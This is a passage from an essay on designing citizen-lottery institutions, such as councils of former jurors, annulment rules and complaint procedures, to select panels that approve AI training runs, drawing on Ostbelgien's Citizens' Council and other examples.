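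Citizens drawn in earlier lotteries could check the organiser, and they have no career or contract to protect. In 2013 Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, proposed a system of several bodies drawn by lot. A Rules Council would write the procedures for the others, and an Oversight Council would supervise the staff and handle complaints. In the comments under the Austrian post, someone called Terry, probably Bouricius, argues that citizens should design procedures without knowing which issues they will apply to, so that they have no reason to favour one side. The post's author replies that this work is too specialised for a random sample, and would have experts propose procedures for citizens to choose between.

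Ostbelgien's permanent Citizens' Council is the nearest working example. Its members have normally taken part in earlier assemblies. They serve for 18 months, choose the topics of new assemblies and follow up those assemblies' recommendations. But they meet part-time and rely on a secretary who works for the parliament. Citizens who depend on staff for information can end up approving whatever the staff suggest, and few could find a fault in a selection algorithm without help.

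Practitioners already divide the work of running an assembly. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* lists separate roles for the commissioning body, the operator, and an oversight or advisory group. Elstub and Khoban regard balanced advisory boards as essential but insufficient, because they can reproduce existing power relationships. An advisory board also cannot block the organiser's decisions.

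An electoral commission would be the best body to run the keyholder lottery in a country where politicians do not control it. It would follow rules passed by the legislature with opposition support, and three of the four institutions that hold the frozen pool's receipts would have to approve each stage. A council of former jurors could review the rules after every draw and propose changes for the panel after next. Its members should be permanently barred from becoming keyholders, so that they never write rules for their own selection.

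### Who runs the first lottery

Somebody has to choose the former jurors or panel members who oversee a lottery. If they are chosen by another lottery, somebody has to organise that one too, and so on back to a person who got the job without a lottery. In California, the chain ends with the governor and a committee of legislators.

Ostbelgien faced this problem in 2019, when its Citizens' Council had no past assemblies of the new kind to draw on. The parliament gave six of the 24 seats to people named by the political parties and six to members of an earlier citizens' panel on childcare. The other 12 members came from a draw among the general public. A third of the seats changed hands every six months, so the founding members had all left after 18 months. The parties' influence was limited, temporary and visible to everyone.

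Public random numbers solve the problem for the first draw itself, but not for decisions that involve judgement, such as those about the register, the eligibility rules and the quotas. A legislature could require a two-thirds majority for the first set of rules and delay the first draw until after the next election. The legislators would then write the rules without knowing which party would be in government when the panel started work.

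The first panel should also have a short term, perhaps six months. Unlike Florence's office-holders, its members should have no say over their successors. If each draw starts again from the full register, a bias in the first panel ends when that panel leaves.

### The power to annul a draw

Somebody must be able to cancel a faulty lottery, as the US government did with its 2011 visa draw, but they could also use that power to redraw because they dislike the result. Before the random numbers exist, nobody knows who will win, so nobody can use a pause to get a panel they prefer. Any one of the four institutions should therefore be able to stop the process for a week while a court considers its complaint. Once the result is out, anyone who dislikes it has a reason to look for faults, so the standard for annulment should be much higher.

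Every volunteer, anyone the organiser rejected, and any of the four institutions should have the right to complain. The deadline for complaints should run from the day the organiser publishes the relevant records, not the day of the draw, so that nobody loses a claim over a hidden error, as some Michigan defendants did. AI developers should be able to submit evidence, but their complaints should not automatically suspend anything, because a company could then delay a panel it expected to be strict.

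The remedy should leave as little to chance as possible:

- If someone ran the program incorrectly, the court orders a new run with the same pool and the same random number. There is only one correct answer, so nobody gets a second draw.
- If one of the 12 was ineligible, only that seat goes to a fresh draw.
- If the pool itself was wrong, the organiser corrects it and uses numbers from lotteries that have not yet taken place.

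The law also has to say how large a fault in the pool must be to annul the draw. A single missing volunteer hardly affects anyone's chances, and annulling the draw for that would give a second chance to whoever had hidden the name. Suppose the organiser secretly deletes six people who are not friendly to it from a pool of 120 in which a fifth are friendly. Calculated exactly for a pool of this size, its chance of a veto rises from 6.2 to 7.6 per cent. If it deletes 60, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 57 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent of the pool, the draw would stand in the first case and be annulled in the second, and nobody would have to prove intent. The organiser should still face prosecution for deliberate deletions within the limit.

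The judges who decide complaints about the lottery should not know who won. The organiser could publish the 12 winning codes and keep the names sealed until the deadline for complaints has passed. A public draw should also select the judges from several courts, using random numbers that no ministry controls. Otherwise a government that couldn't rig the keyholder lottery might try to pick the judge who could annul it.

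All this takes time, and the cluster needs keyholders in the meantime. If the old panel stayed until the case ended, its supporters would have a reason to sue, and so would opponents of AI training if nobody could approve a run. Holding the draw four months before the new panel's term begins would avoid most of these cases. If one was still unresolved on the first day of the term, the old panel could stay for up to 60 days. After that, its members would have to leave even if the court had not ruled, and new runs would wait.
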